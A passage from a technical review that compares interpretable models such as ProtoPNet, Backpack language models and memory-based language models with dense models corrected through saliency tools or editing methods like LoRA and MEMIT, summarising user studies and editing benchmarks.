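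To test the method with a known flaw, Bontempelli and colleagues took photographs of five bird species and added coloured squares to the training images of three. Each of the three had its own colour, and the test images had no squares. They gave ProtoPDebug one example of each square to forget and compared it with these baselines:

- an ordinary ProtoPNet trained on the same images
- a ProtoPNet trained on images without the squares
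- IAIA-BL, an earlier method that penalises a ProtoPNet for matching prototypes to pixels that people have marked as irrelevant

The ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did much worse on the test images than the clean model, which was trained without them. ProtoPDebug matched the clean model with its three corrections. With pixels marked in three images, IAIA-BL did no better than the ordinary ProtoPNet, and even with pixels marked in every training image, it fell short of the clean model. A forbidden patch applies to every photograph that contains it, whereas a pixel mask covers only one.

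All the baselines were ProtoPNets, so the study did not compare them with a dense network corrected through saliency maps. The paper describes a method that would have made this comparison possible. In "Right for the right reasons", people mark the irrelevant pixels in training images, and training then penalises the network whenever its gradient, the quantity in a basic saliency map, is large at those pixels. This works on any network with gradients, so the researchers could have planted the same squares in a dense network's training data and compared the two repairs.

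They also tried ProtoPDebug on flaws that they hadn't planted. They chose five bird species for which ProtoPNet depended heavily on the background, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62, with gains for four of the five species. Averaged over the paper's figures for all ten prototypes, the share of each prototype's strongest activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.72 to 0.88. New confounds appeared during debugging. After the user rejected tree branches for one species, the model began to use a chain instead, and removing the chain took a second round of feedback.

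The last test used chest X-rays. Other researchers had shown that a classifier trained on these images relied on marks and other shortcuts to detect COVID-19. Over three rounds of correction, ProtoPDebug raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54 on X-rays from collections not used in training, which is a harder test than new images from the same source. That score is still poor for a diagnostic tool. The feedback covered only obvious confounds, such as areas outside the body, and the researchers suggest that a medical expert could give more detailed feedback.

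These results show that the repair works once someone supplies the right feedback. They provide little evidence about whether people can supply it, because Bontempelli and colleagues describe no recruited participants, and the correct feedback in the planted test was known in advance. The researchers also switched off the step that replaces each prototype with a real training patch, because it pulled prototypes toward the confounds and made the ordinary ProtoPNet look worse. This made the comparison fairer but weakened the link between what the network computes and the picture a user inspects.

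Of the later studies that involved users, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) comes closest to a debugging test. The researchers planted confounding patches in bird photographs, trained a ProtoPNet and asked users to find and remove the affected prototypes. The researchers inspected the model's 1,509 prototypes themselves and judged 27 to be clearly confounded, or about one in 56. The study also trained ProtoPDebug models, so it compares ways of editing a ProtoPNet.

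In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users instead looked for prototypes that mixed two different visual patterns. They sorted the patches into two groups, and the program split the prototype accordingly. Users then judged whether each half was more consistent than the original. This edit makes the model easier to read, but an inconsistent prototype doesn't necessarily cause errors, and a prototype that consistently matches patches of sea might.

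### Prototypes and heat maps on the same tasks

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, put transparent models and a post hoc tool through the same human tests. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers in each, 950 people in total, and compared four kinds of explanation:

- **GradCAM**, a post hoc tool that draws a heat map over the parts of an image that contributed to a network's prediction
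- **BagNet**, a transparent model that scores small regions separately and adds up the scores, so its heat map shows the actual evidence for each class
- **ProtoPNet**
- **ProtoTree**, a transparent model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a prototype is present

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class. The classes were bird species with their names hidden, so participants had to rely on the explanations. The figures after ± are standard deviations across participants.

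| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted (chance 50%) | Wrong predictions rejected (chance 50%) | Correct class chosen, model right (chance 25%) | Correct class chosen, model wrong (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% ± 21.5 | 32.8% ± 24.3 | 71.2% ± 33.3 | 26.4% ± 19.8 |
| BagNet | 75.6% ± 23.4 | 42.4% ± 28.7 | 45.6% ± 28.0 | 32.0% ± 20.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% ± 24.9 | 46.4% ± 35.9 | 54.5% ± 30.3 | – |
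| ProtoTree | 66.0% ± 33.8 | 37.2% ± 34.4 | 33.8% ± 15.9 | – |

Participants accepted most predictions whether or not they were right. With GradCAM they accepted 67.2% of the wrong ones, and with ProtoPNet 53.6%.

Whether GradCAM or ProtoPNet helped users more depended on the task. GradCAM users chose the correct class 16.7 percentage points more often than ProtoPNet users when the model was right (rough 95% interval 4 to 29), but ProtoPNet users rejected the model's prediction 13.6 points more often when it was wrong (rough 95% interval 2 to 26). The second result matters more for debugging, because debugging means looking for errors. But ProtoPNet users still rejected wrong predictions no better than chance, so the prototypes may only have misled them less than GradCAM's heatmaps did. The study has no ProtoPNet result for choosing the correct class when the model was wrong, which would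 have been a useful check.

BagNet's results show that an exact explanation can still be hard to read. The model always predicts the class whose heat map has the highest total, yet when it was right, participants shown four maps identified its prediction only 50.4% of the time. With GradCAM, a post hoc approximation, the figure was 69.2%.

All of these tasks are proxies for debugging. Judging a single prediction comes closest, because it can reveal an error, but participants didn't have to say what was wrong with the model or whether it would make the same mistake again. They also weren't good judges of their own understanding, which they rated 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered to 3.5 when they saw their scores. For GradCAM, automatic measures of how well a heat map picks out the object had almost no relationship with people's confidence in the predictions.

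*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE is unfair to prototype models because it hid the similarity scores, grouped the prototypes by class and required finely graded ratings of vague qualities. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations in response to pilot studies. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction includes ten prototypes with their source images, heat maps, scores and weights. ProtoTree has up to ten decisions per photograph, and participants made only the last two. The objection is fair for experts using ProtoPNet, who would want the scores, but less convincing for ordinary users, who would have to cope with everything the researchers left out.

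*DisParQ* (2026) borrows from HIVE to test newer prototype models. In 21 questions, participants saw a prototype and chose which of four marked regions in a new image the model had matched to it. In another 21, they rated whether a prototype's example pictures showed the same part. Participants rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than those of another method, CFM, on photographs of cars, but on a more varied dataset they gave all three methods in the study similarly low ratings. These tests check whether people can read a prototype, which they would need to do before using one to find a bug.

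### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared a prototype model with post hoc tools. The models predicted whether excerpts from film reviews were positive or, from tabular data, whether people earned more than $50,000. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and ten of them came back for a second test.

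The prototype model stored whole reviews or records as examples, not parts of them. It was almost as accurate as the ordinary network, at 80.6% against 80.9% on reviews and 81.9% against 83.5% on incomes. The post hoc tools were LIME, Anchor and a "decision boundary" method. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction usually stays the same, and the decision boundary method changes an input step by step until the prediction flips. A composite condition combined all four kinds of explanation.

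Students took two tests. In forward simulation, they studied 16 examples, then predicted the model's output for new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for an altered version. For example, one review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the altered version had "bothers" in place of "sucks" and a few other changes. The model classified both versions as positive.

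Students did each test first without explanations and then with them. The researchers balanced the examples so that guessing would score 50%. Before seeing explanations, students averaged 69.7% on the forward test and 63.1% on the counterfactual test. The table shows how much scores changed with explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
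|---|---|---|
| Prototype model | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the prototype model's gain on the counterfactual test was statistically significant (p = 0.032). When the researchers grouped the results by type of data, the only significant gain was LIME's on the income data, at 11.3 points (p = 0.014). Two of the 20 results were therefore significant, when one would be expected by chance if no explanation helped. The prototype model's lead over LIME on the counterfactual test was only about 4 points, far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

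Bontempelli and colleagues cite this study as evidence that part-prototypes help people anticipate a model's reasoning. The study supports this claim less strongly than they suggest, because the benefit appeared on only one of the two tests and the prototypes weren't part-prototypes.

The study's design is good because it gives a transparent model and a dense model with post hoc tools the same task, keeps their accuracy nearly equal and measures what people knew beforehand. But it tests whether people can predict a model's output, which is only a proxy for debugging, as it was in Wong's photograph-guessing test. The students' ratings of the explanations were no better as a guide, since on the review task an increase from 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

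*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked people to anticipate failures, which is closer to debugging. Two groups of 25 users predicted how a program would drive a simulated racing car in familiar and unfamiliar situations. The paper reports that prototypes helped users anticipate where the program would fail, but did not make them more confident overall. This result may not carry over from driving to image classification.

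### Saliency maps on their own

Other experiments have tested saliency maps without comparing them with a transparent model. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, planted a possible shortcut in photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers by writing a caption on each one. They trained several networks, varying how often the caption was wrong, then tested each network on photographs without captions to show whether it had relied on the picture or the caption.

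Fifty Mechanical Turk workers looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is close to a real debugging task because the workers had to work out what the model relied on, but it was easier than most because they knew there were only two possibilities.

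The paper's own tool, TCAV, uses the same kind of concept vector as a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. For each image in a class, it measures whether a small step in the concept's direction would raise the class's score. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would:

TCAV = (number of images in the class with ∇h(z) · v > 0) / (number of images in the class)

Here z is the image's activations, h computes the class's score from them, and v is the concept's vector. TCAV scores closely matched what the networks had relied on. But the workers never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with them.

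The 54-person study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people hesitated to reject a model with a planted background bug, also tested other bugs. In one test, the researchers mislabelled some training images. The saliency maps for those images looked much the same as the maps from a model trained on the right labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. In another, they reset the weights in a network's last layer to random values. Participants firmly rejected that model because its predictions were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. The researchers note that people can recognise dog breeds themselves. If participants couldn't check the predictions, as when reading X-rays, they might have relied more on the maps or missed the bug.

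An analyst often doesn't know what flaw to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the example of an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. The researchers planted three such signals in training images: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They confirmed that adding the signal to other images made each flawed model switch to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and sound models less than 10% of the time.

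Saliency maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but the methods did poorly with the blur. The maps also highlighted the tag for a sound model that ignored it. For dog photographs with a tag, the similarity between a model's maps and a map showing only the tag was 0.71 to 0.88 for the flawed model, depending on the method, and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound one. An analyst who saw the tag highlighted therefore couldn't safely conclude that the model was using it.

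The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend dog-breed models for use. They told a randomly chosen subset about the possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad saliency maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

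| Information shown | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, flawed model | Warned, sound model | Warned, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the flawed model. People with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it one point below the sound model, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The tools may therefore have made their users a little more cautious. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the flawed model. TCAV can test a concept only if someone thinks of it, which may explain why the warning mattered so much.

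*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some post hoc tools may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing how well tools do this. Like the simulated agents in the missing-value study, the score doesn't test whether people would notice the signal.

### Inferences across different experiments

In the caption experiment, the Turk workers had to infer the flaw from maps, whereas ProtoPDebug was given the correct feedback, so its experiment with the coloured squares tested only the repair. The gap between the 52% from the caption experiment and ProtoPDebug's full recovery is therefore not evidence that prototypes are better for debugging. A better comparison for the caption experiment would be a group of workers looking through a ProtoPNet's patches without knowing about the squares.

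The case against relying on saliency maps alone is stronger, because people struggled with several kinds of map, across different flaws and tasks. The three bug-detection experiments aren't fully independent, since Been Kim, one of TCAV's inventors, worked on all of them. But a separate team ran HIVE, and its participants also accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw with GradCAM. These results cover only some post hoc tools, and the warned TCAV group did better than the people with saliency maps.

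Prototypes may still help people find unknown flaws. A saliency map can highlight a hospital tag only if the analyst opens an image that contains one. A ProtoPNet that relies on the tag would probably store it as a prototype, so anyone who looked through the prototypes could find it without knowing which images to check. This advantage might disappear if the flaw is a blurred background, which is hard to recognise in a small patch, or if the model has 2,000 prototypes to look through. Adding a ProtoPNet group to the 2022 experiment, with the same planted signals and no warning to participants about them, would test this.

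## Backpack language models against fine-tuning and locate-and-edit methods

Unlike an image classifier, which chooses among a fixed set of classes, a language model has to predict the next word of any text, so an edit that corrects one fact can damage many other things the model does. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) designed a transparent language model that people could edit more narrowly. A follow-up study tested edits to it alongside LoRA and MEMIT, two common ways of editing dense models.

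### How a Backpack predicts a word

Most language models are transformers, which pass a text through many layers. Each layer mixes information from all the words so far, so by the last layer any one word's contribution is very hard to separate from the rest.

A Backpack keeps these contributions apart. It has 16 vectors for each word in its vocabulary, called sense vectors, and they are the same in every sentence. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far, giving each one a weight that depends on the text:

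h = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_jℓ c(x_j)_ℓ

Here x_j is the jth word of the text, c(x_j)_ℓ is that word's ℓth sense vector, and α_jℓ is that vector's non-negative weight. Each word w in the vocabulary has an output vector E_w and gets the score E_w · h. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

Once the model has set the weights, it only adds up the weighted sense vectors, so people can read a sense vector by listing the words it scores highest. One sense of "science" gives high scores to "fiction" and "fictional", and another to "replication" and "citation". The model learned these senses without labels, and they don't correspond to dictionary meanings.

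A Backpack's sense weights come from an ordinary transformer, which is opaque, so researchers can see what a sense contributes to a prediction but not why the model gave it a large weight. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks aren't inherently interpretable, and that they don't think any architecture is.

The design also makes the model larger. The biggest Backpack has 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer that sets the weights. It predicts web text about as well as a standalone transformer with 124 million parameters, but it scored 76.3% on a test of English grammar, while the standalone transformer scored 81.9%.

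### One fact, three ways to edit it

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates editing with the sentence "The capital of Nauru is Yaren". The model splits rare words into pieces, so "Nauru" contains the piece "aur", and "Yaren" becomes "Y" and "aren".

Suppose someone adds a vector Δ to one sense vector of "aur". In any text, the score of "Y" then changes by:

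α × (E_Y · Δ)

As an invented example, suppose E_Y · Δ is 4. In a sentence that asks for Nauru's capital, the weight α might be 0.5, so the score of "Y" rises by 2. Its odds against any word with an unchanged score then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. In a sentence about Nauru's beaches, α might be 0.05, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. The change doesn't affect text without the piece "aur".

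Editing a sense vector is much like editing a GAM's curve, except that the context scales the effect. An analyst can calculate exactly how the edit changes the model's output on a given text, but can't tell in advance which texts will give the edited sense a large weight.

Hewitt and colleagues automate the edit with sense fine-tuning, so nobody has to read the sense vectors. The method scores each sense vector by its weight in the example, minus a multiple of its average weight in ordinary text. It then selects about ten of the 804,112 sense vectors for each example and trains only those.

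LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix M and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to M:

M′ = M + QR

If M is 768 by 3,072, it has about 2.4 million entries. With a rank of 8, Q is 768 by 8 and R is 8 by 3,072, so LoRA trains only 30,720 numbers. To teach the model about Nauru, LoRA adjusts Q and R by gradient descent until "Yaren" becomes more likely after "The capital of Nauru is", but the method doesn't restrict the change to the word "Nauru".

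MEMIT does tie the change to a word. It edits the small networks inside a transformer's layers, called MLPs, and treats each as a memory in which one pattern of activations calls up another. If someone names "Nauru" as the subject, MEMIT works as follows:

1. It takes the activations h at the last piece of "Nauru" in a chosen layer.
2. It uses gradient descent to find a vector d such that replacing h with h + d makes "Yaren" as likely as possible. It averages over several random opening phrases so that the change works in more than one context.
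3. It alters the MLP weights in several layers so that "Nauru" now produces activations close to h + d.

MEMIT is called a locate-and-edit method because it follows a step called causal tracing, which is used to look for the layers that matter most for recalling facts. Hewitt and colleagues cite research that found causal tracing a poor guide to where an edit will work best. The layers after the edited ones also process the new activations in complicated ways, so an analyst has to run the model to find out what the edit does.

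### Simple examples and harder tests

In the 2024 study, the researchers gave each method one simple example of each behaviour, then tested it on more complicated text. They used six datasets.

| Dataset | Training example | Test text | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "The capital of Romania is Bucuresti" | A paragraph leading up to the capital | Capital gets at least 20% probability |
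| Company heads | "The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo" | A paragraph leading up to the CEO's name | Name gets at least 5% |
| Stereotypes | A statement that researchers are coldhearted, as something to avoid | A natural sentence expressing the stereotype | Stereotype gets less than 0.1% |
| Pronouns | "The nurse said", then "she" or "he" | A more complex sentence about the same job | Neither pronoun is over 1.5 times as likely as the other |
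| Rare verbs | "The pilots screen", not "screens" | The same verbs in harder grammar | Correct form is at least 16 times as likely |
| Recent entities | A paragraph about, say, a singer | The start of the singer's Wikipedia article | Correct name gets at least 5% |

The model learned all the examples in a dataset together, and the datasets ranged from 20 jobs to 1,053 stereotypes. The researchers also capped the rise in its loss on general web text at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text.

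The evaluation also included texts called hard negatives, which test whether the model applies an edit too widely. A model that has learned Japan's capital should still predict "Kyoto" in a paragraph about Kyoto's temples. A model edited to balance the pronouns it uses for nurses should still write "she" if the text has already called the nurse "her".

These success thresholds are fairly lenient for facts. An edit to a country's capital can count as successful even if the model would give a different continuation 80% of the time.

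### Editing different parts of one Backpack

The first comparison used only the 170-million-parameter Backpack. The researchers edited it by sense fine-tuning, by LoRA and by full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. The table shows success rates before editing and the change in percentage points under the strictest cap.

| Dataset | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
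|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 9.9% | +2.0 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| Company heads | 3.1% | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| Pronouns | 9.2% | −0.5 | −0.8 | +12.0 |
| Rare verbs | 56.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 | +10.6 |
| Recent entities | 23.0% | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Average | 29.6% | +0.3 | +0.1 | +4.8 |

Most of the average gain comes from the pronoun and rare-verb datasets. On the other four, sense fine-tuning gained only 1.6 points on average, and on capitals its lead over full fine-tuning is small enough to be noise. The method seems better suited to shifting the balance between two common words than to teaching the model a fact.

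Sense fine-tuning's average lead over full fine-tuning, the next-best method, narrowed only under the loosest cap. Under the 0.01% cap, sense fine-tuning gained an average of 6.0 points, full fine-tuning 0.8 and LoRA 0.6. Under the loosest cap, 0.1%, sense fine-tuning gained 8.6, full fine-tuning 5.7 and LoRA 3.4.

All three methods edited the same transparent model, so the comparison tests which parameters are best to change, not whether a transparent model is easier to edit than a dense one. The Backpack's structure may have favoured sense fine-tuning over the other two methods. One network generates all the sense vectors, so full fine-tuning can alter the senses of unrelated words, whereas sense fine-tuning stores a separate change for each chosen vector.

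LoRA changed only the transformer's MLPs. In a Backpack, the transformer sets the weight on each sense, so LoRA could probably change how much the model used a sense but not what that sense contributed. LoRA did much better on a dense model in the next comparison, though that model was far larger. Hewitt and colleagues give no results for MEMIT on the Backpack.

Sense fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting the hard negatives. Under the loosest cap, it raised their average loss by 2.2, from an initial 24.8, while full fine-tuning lowered it by 0.1 and LoRA raised it by 0.3. The largest rise, 7.2, was on the stereotype dataset, where the model became worse at predicting plain definitions of the groups as it learned to avoid stereotypes about them.

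This fits how the edit works, since a changed sense vector applies wherever its word appears. The cap on general loss didn't prevent it, presumably because each of these words is rare in general text. The average rise fell to 0.4 under the middle cap and to zero under the strictest, so the 4.8-point gain came with almost no measured over-application.

### Adding the Backpack's edit to a dense model

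GPT-J, a dense model with 6 billion parameters, has no sense vectors. For the second comparison, the researchers edited the small Backpack and added the resulting change in its predictions to GPT-J's predictions:

log p_new = log p_GPT-J + β (log p_edited Backpack − log p_original Backpack) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β controls the strength of the change. An edit that makes "Yaren" more likely in the Backpack also makes it more likely in the combined system, without changing GPT-J's weights. The table compares the average gains, in percentage points, from this method and from fine-tuning GPT-J directly.

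| Cap on the rise in general loss | Full fine-tuning of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J | GPT-J plus the Backpack's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +11.5 | +10.8 | +8.3 |
| 0.01% | +2.3 | +6.1 | +5.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0 | +1.0 | +4.1 |

This comes closer to comparing transparent and dense models, because it tests editing a dense model directly against applying an edit taken from a transparent one. The better choice depends on how much damage to the dense model's general performance the user can accept.

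Which method works better also depends on the kind of edit. Under the middle cap, LoRA raised success by 16.6 points on company heads and 11.1 on capitals, while the Backpack edit raised it by 1.0 and 6.4. The Backpack edit did better on stereotypes, pronouns and rare verbs (18.1 points against 6.2 on rare verbs).

Under the strictest cap, LoRA's gain on company heads dropped from 16.6 points to zero. This surprisingly abrupt drop may partly reflect how the researchers kept each method under the cap. They could lower β in steps of 0.1 until the combined system met the cap, but for direct fine-tuning they had to stop at the last pass through the training data that stayed under it. The test would have been fairer if they had scaled down a finished LoRA edit in the same way. They also tried 25 settings for each method on the Backpack but only ten for each on GPT-J, although they had found every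 method very sensitive to its settings.

The comparison also needed a small dense model as a control. The formula works with any pair of original and edited models that tokenize text the same way as GPT-J, so the researchers could have fine-tuned a small transformer and added the resulting change to GPT-J instead. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the sense vectors and how much from making the edit in a separate model.

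Loss on the hard negatives followed the same pattern. Adding the Backpack's change raised it by 2.29 under the loosest cap and 0.53 under the middle one, but did not raise it under the strictest. Direct fine-tuning barely raised it under any cap.

### Telling MEMIT which word to edit

The third comparison used only dense models, all from the Pythia family. When the methods received only plain text, LoRA did best on average, ahead of full fine-tuning and MEMIT. The researchers then helped MEMIT by marking the subject of each sentence, such as "Romania" or "nurse". The table shows MEMIT's gains in percentage points on the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, under the 0.01% cap.

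| Dataset | Plain text | Subject marked |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | +2.7 | +21.0 |
| Company heads | +1.7 | +21.8 |
| Pronouns | +7.3 | +32.2 |
| Stereotypes | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Rare verbs | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Both columns use the same model and method, so the difference comes from the extra information. With plain text, MEMIT treated all of "The capital of Romania is" as the subject and edited the activations at "is". A later paragraph may mention Romania long before it mentions the capital, so an edit at "is" would probably have little effect there.

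Sense fine-tuning didn't need this help, because the Backpack's weights already show which words matter for a prediction. That is an advantage of the design, but perhaps a small one in practice, because someone correcting a fact about Romania nearly always knows that the fact is about Romania. The marked version is therefore the more realistic test for facts.

MEMIT gained 21.0 points on capitals with the dense model, and sense fine-tuning gained 4.3 with the Backpack under the same cap, but this is not a fair comparison of the methods. The dense model is about 40 times larger, and the Backpack received no marked subjects. A fair test would use both methods on models of similar ability and give them the same information.

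MEMIT harmed performance on the hard negatives least and often improved it slightly. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it generalised too little to do much harm. These results appear to cover only the plain-text version, so they don't show whether the much larger gains had side effects. LoRA and full fine-tuning made the Pythia models noticeably worse at repeating a pronoun already used in the text.

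### A small direct test on pronouns

Hewitt and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their 2023 Backpack paper. While reading sense vectors, they noticed that the tenth sense of words such as "nurse" and "CEO" favoured the stereotypical pronoun, and they tried to reduce the bias by shrinking that sense. In a transformer trained on the same text, they took the vector for each job and removed the direction that separates "he" from "she".

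The bias ratio is how many times likelier the favoured pronoun is than the other, so 1 would mean no bias. Removing the tenth sense lowered the Backpack's ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and adjusting the amount removed for each occupation lowered it to 2.16. The transformer's ratio fell only from 7.02 to 6.72.

The researchers found a flaw by inspecting a transparent model, then reduced the flaw. A dense model with similar general loss did worse on the same measure, but its repair adapted a 2016 technique for simpler word vectors. MEMIT's 32.2-point gain on pronouns suggests that a stronger tool can correct this bias in a dense model. The test used short, simple sentences, and the results don't measure damage to other behaviour.

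The same paper edits a fact by replacing "Apple" with "HP" in the senses of "MacBook". The edited model wrote about the MacBook as an HP product, but the paper gives only sample texts for this edit and no success rate. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't test whether Backpacks work at larger sizes. Later work has mostly applied the design to new tasks, such as document ranking in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025).

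### Writing facts to a separate memory

Other researchers make facts easier to edit by keeping them outside the main network. Das, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Larimar*, attach a memory matrix to a language model and train the two together. An encoder turns new facts into vectors, the rows of Z. The program then finds the memory M that best reproduces them:

minimise over M: ‖Z − W M‖²

W records how strongly each fact uses each row of the memory. The program solves this directly, without gradient descent, and can remove a fact by reversing the update. When a question resembles a stored fact, the model reads the memory and uses the result to write its answer.

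Das and colleagues compared Larimar with ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, which edits one fact at a time. Both used GPT-J as the language model.

| Measure | ROME | Larimar |
|---|---|---|
| New answer more likely than the old one | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Same, with the question reworded | 99.1% | 88.4% |
| Facts about similar subjects preserved | 78.9% | 80.4% |
| Supposedly deleted answer recovered by rewording | 29.0% | 17.6% |
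| Editing time | 13.9 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

Larimar is much faster and hides deleted answers better. MEMIT's figure for hiding them was 49.3%. ROME's edits carry over better to reworded questions, though storing two rewordings of each fact raised Larimar's score to 93.6%. Larimar recalled nearly all the facts stored at once up to 512, the number of rows in its memory, but only 82% of 1,024. MEMIT handled large batches better.

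Most of the ROME and MEMIT figures come from earlier papers. More importantly, Larimar's memory isn't readable, because each fact is spread across many rows of numbers. The results suggest that a separate memory makes editing faster, which is a different advantage from being able to read the model.

Published scores for methods that edit dense models may also be too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) examines teacher forcing, a common practice in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words of an answer while checking the later ones. To test "Port Louis", for example, the tester supplies "Port" and checks whether the model continues with "Louis". When the models had to write the whole answer themselves, every editing method scored lower, and the weaker methods' scores fell the most.

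ROME's 99.9% has a related problem. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one, even though the model could still write something else.

Recent methods for editing dense models have also moved towards separate memories. In *MEMOIR*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) give a trained model a dedicated set of parameters for new facts. They report that existing methods for making many edits over time generalise poorly, interfere with earlier edits or fail to scale.

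### Databases that people can read

Storing facts in a database makes them readable as well as editable. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, train a model to look facts up instead of memorising them. For example, after "Napoleon was born on", the model writes a query for Napoleon's birth date, receives the date from the database and continues the sentence. The training loss excludes the returned facts, so the model is not trained to memorise them. Changing a fact means editing its database entry.

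Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) renamed the design a limited memory language model in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. In the 2025 version, the largest model had 382 million parameters. When it wrote biographies, 31.9% of its factual claims were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 12.8% for the limited memory model without its database.

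Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of forgetting 5% of a benchmark about 200 fictional authors, both starting from the same 1-billion-parameter model. Deleting the database entries produced a model that was indistinguishable, in a statistical test, from one that had never seen that data, and its other abilities didn't suffer. NPO, which retrains a dense model's weights to forget, damaged some of the model's other abilities.

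This is close to a direct comparison on editing, but the alternative tested is a retraining method instead of MEMIT or ROME. Zhao and colleagues also caution that probability-based scores aren't directly comparable between the two kinds of model. The test covers deleting facts, the task a database suits best.

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) shows that deletion can be less complete than it looks. Raeesi and Roed deleted facts in 12,228 trials, then asked the model for them with the database switched on and off. With it off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time, so the facts were not stored in its weights.

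With the database on, the model still gave the deleted answer 0.7% of the time with the original database, and up to 13.6% of the time with databases the researchers had built to make forgetting difficult. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, an entry for the seat of its government could still lead the model to Washington, D.C. The model had answered only about a third of the questions in that hardest set correctly before the deletions, so it kept roughly two fifths of its correct answers.

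People can investigate this failure because the system records which entries the model retrieved. An administrator could find the remaining entry and delete it too. But they would first have to notice the problem, and the audit didn't test whether people do.

A newer version is more accurate but loses some of this transparency. In *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model searches with its internal activations instead of a written query. With 360 million parameters, it correctly answered 21.2% of a set of difficult factual questions, compared with 5.6% for the earlier design and 0.3% for an ordinary model. It passed the same deletion test without losing other abilities. People can still read and edit the stored facts and trace them to their source documents, but they can no longer read the search queries.

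## An 8-billion-parameter concept model and the steering of dense language models

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. It is a concept bottleneck model that writes text, and it is about 50 times larger than the largest Backpack, which has 170 million parameters. Many of Steerling-8B's internal parts have names, whereas a Backpack's sense vectors have no official meanings. The company proposes correcting the model's outputs by strengthening or weakening named concepts.

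Earlier concept bottleneck language models were narrower. For CB-LLM (2025), Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to write a short list of concepts for each task, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. Steerling's list has more than 33,000 concepts. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling, used a language model to tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text.

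### How Steerling splits a word's score

Steerling writes by filling in blanks, 64 positions at a time. At each position, a transformer produces a list of numbers, h. An ordinary language model would turn h directly into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Steerling first rewrites it as a sum of three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = Σ k_i K_i,  û = Σ u_j U_j

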